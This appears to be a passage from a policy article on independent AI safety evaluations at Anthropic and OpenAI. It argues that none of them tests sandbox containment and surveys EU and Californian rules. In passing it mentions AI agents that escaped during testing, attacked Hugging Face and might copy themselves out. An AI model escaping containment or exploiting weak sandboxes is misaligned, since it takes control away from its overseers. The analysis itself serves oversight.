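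The new programme is still much better than six days and a scope that excluded OpenAI's own conduct, and no law required the company to offer it. OpenAI calls it a pilot and a first phase, so later agreements may be broader. But the critics are right about the terms announced in November, because an employee investigating a safety problem would not usually need the company's permission to discuss it with a colleague.

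Anthropic compares its outside evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects six people with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the reading an employee has to do.

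Krell sells security services, but his point matches METR's experience in August, when three people could read only a small part of the evidence themselves. Wide access helps only if evaluators have time to use it. A larger team or a narrower question, like those at OpenAI, could make the work manageable. OpenAI's approach would be easier to defend if the assessors had chosen the questions.

### Whether anyone tests the sandboxes

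None of the assessments announced at either company examines the sandbox itself. At OpenAI, Apollo, METR and Transluce are studying how models behave and whether tests and monitors detect misbehaviour, while Goodfire is studying the models' internal workings. At Anthropic, SecureBio is reviewing biological and chemical risks. A model could pass every alignment test and still be running in an environment with an open connection.

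METR's terms at Anthropic cover incidents and company practices, so it could examine containment there. Accenture's tests of safeguards might also include containment, although Anthropic said in September that the details were "still being worked out". At OpenAI, such work is most likely to happen in the planned follow-up on monitoring. Apollo's study of internal use may find escape attempts, but it would reveal a weak sandbox only if a model happened to find the weakness during the study.

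An embedded evaluator would be well placed to test a sandbox directly. It could compare the instructions given to a model with the actual network settings, which would have exposed the mistake in Irregular's exercises. It could also try to reach an outside address from a sample of environments, check which runs shared credentials, and trigger a harmless alarm to see how quickly staff respond. None of these checks requires access to a model's architecture or customers' data, and most could be repeated after every repair. The results would be easy to publish as counts, without technical details.

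### What governments require

Anthropic and OpenAI can each change the terms of their programmes or end them, whereas bank examiners do not need a bank's invitation. Governments have so far done little to require outside tests of containment.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which both companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its "safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A sandbox is ordinarily a safety control, so an auditor could include one in an assessment, but OpenAI already counts a programme without a sandbox test towards its commitment.

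Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattacks. The risks include those from a model's development, which could cover an agent that breaks out during a test. However, Article 2 excludes most research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Act may not apply to a research model that its developer never intends to sell, like the one behind most of the July attack.

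The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, includes sandboxes around models among its measures against insider threats. It counts a model that might copy itself out of the company as one of those threats. The code also expects signatories to use independent evaluators in many cases, but those evaluators assess the model's risks, so a company could follow the code without any outsider testing its sandbox. The code's emphasis on stolen weights leaves another gap, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage without moving their weights.

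Laws about auditors can also fail to ensure that containment is checked. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, proposed that state-approved private organisations certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain some protection in court. The rules for sandboxes would then depend largely on what each certifying organisation decided to check. The 2025 version of another Californian bill, AB 1405, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Those rules could make audits more trustworthy, but they would not require developers to have their test environments audited.

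California's lawsuit against OpenAI addresses containment during internal testing much more directly. The state did not need a special AI law to bring the suit. If the state wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. That order would bind only OpenAI and would come long after the agents had escaped.
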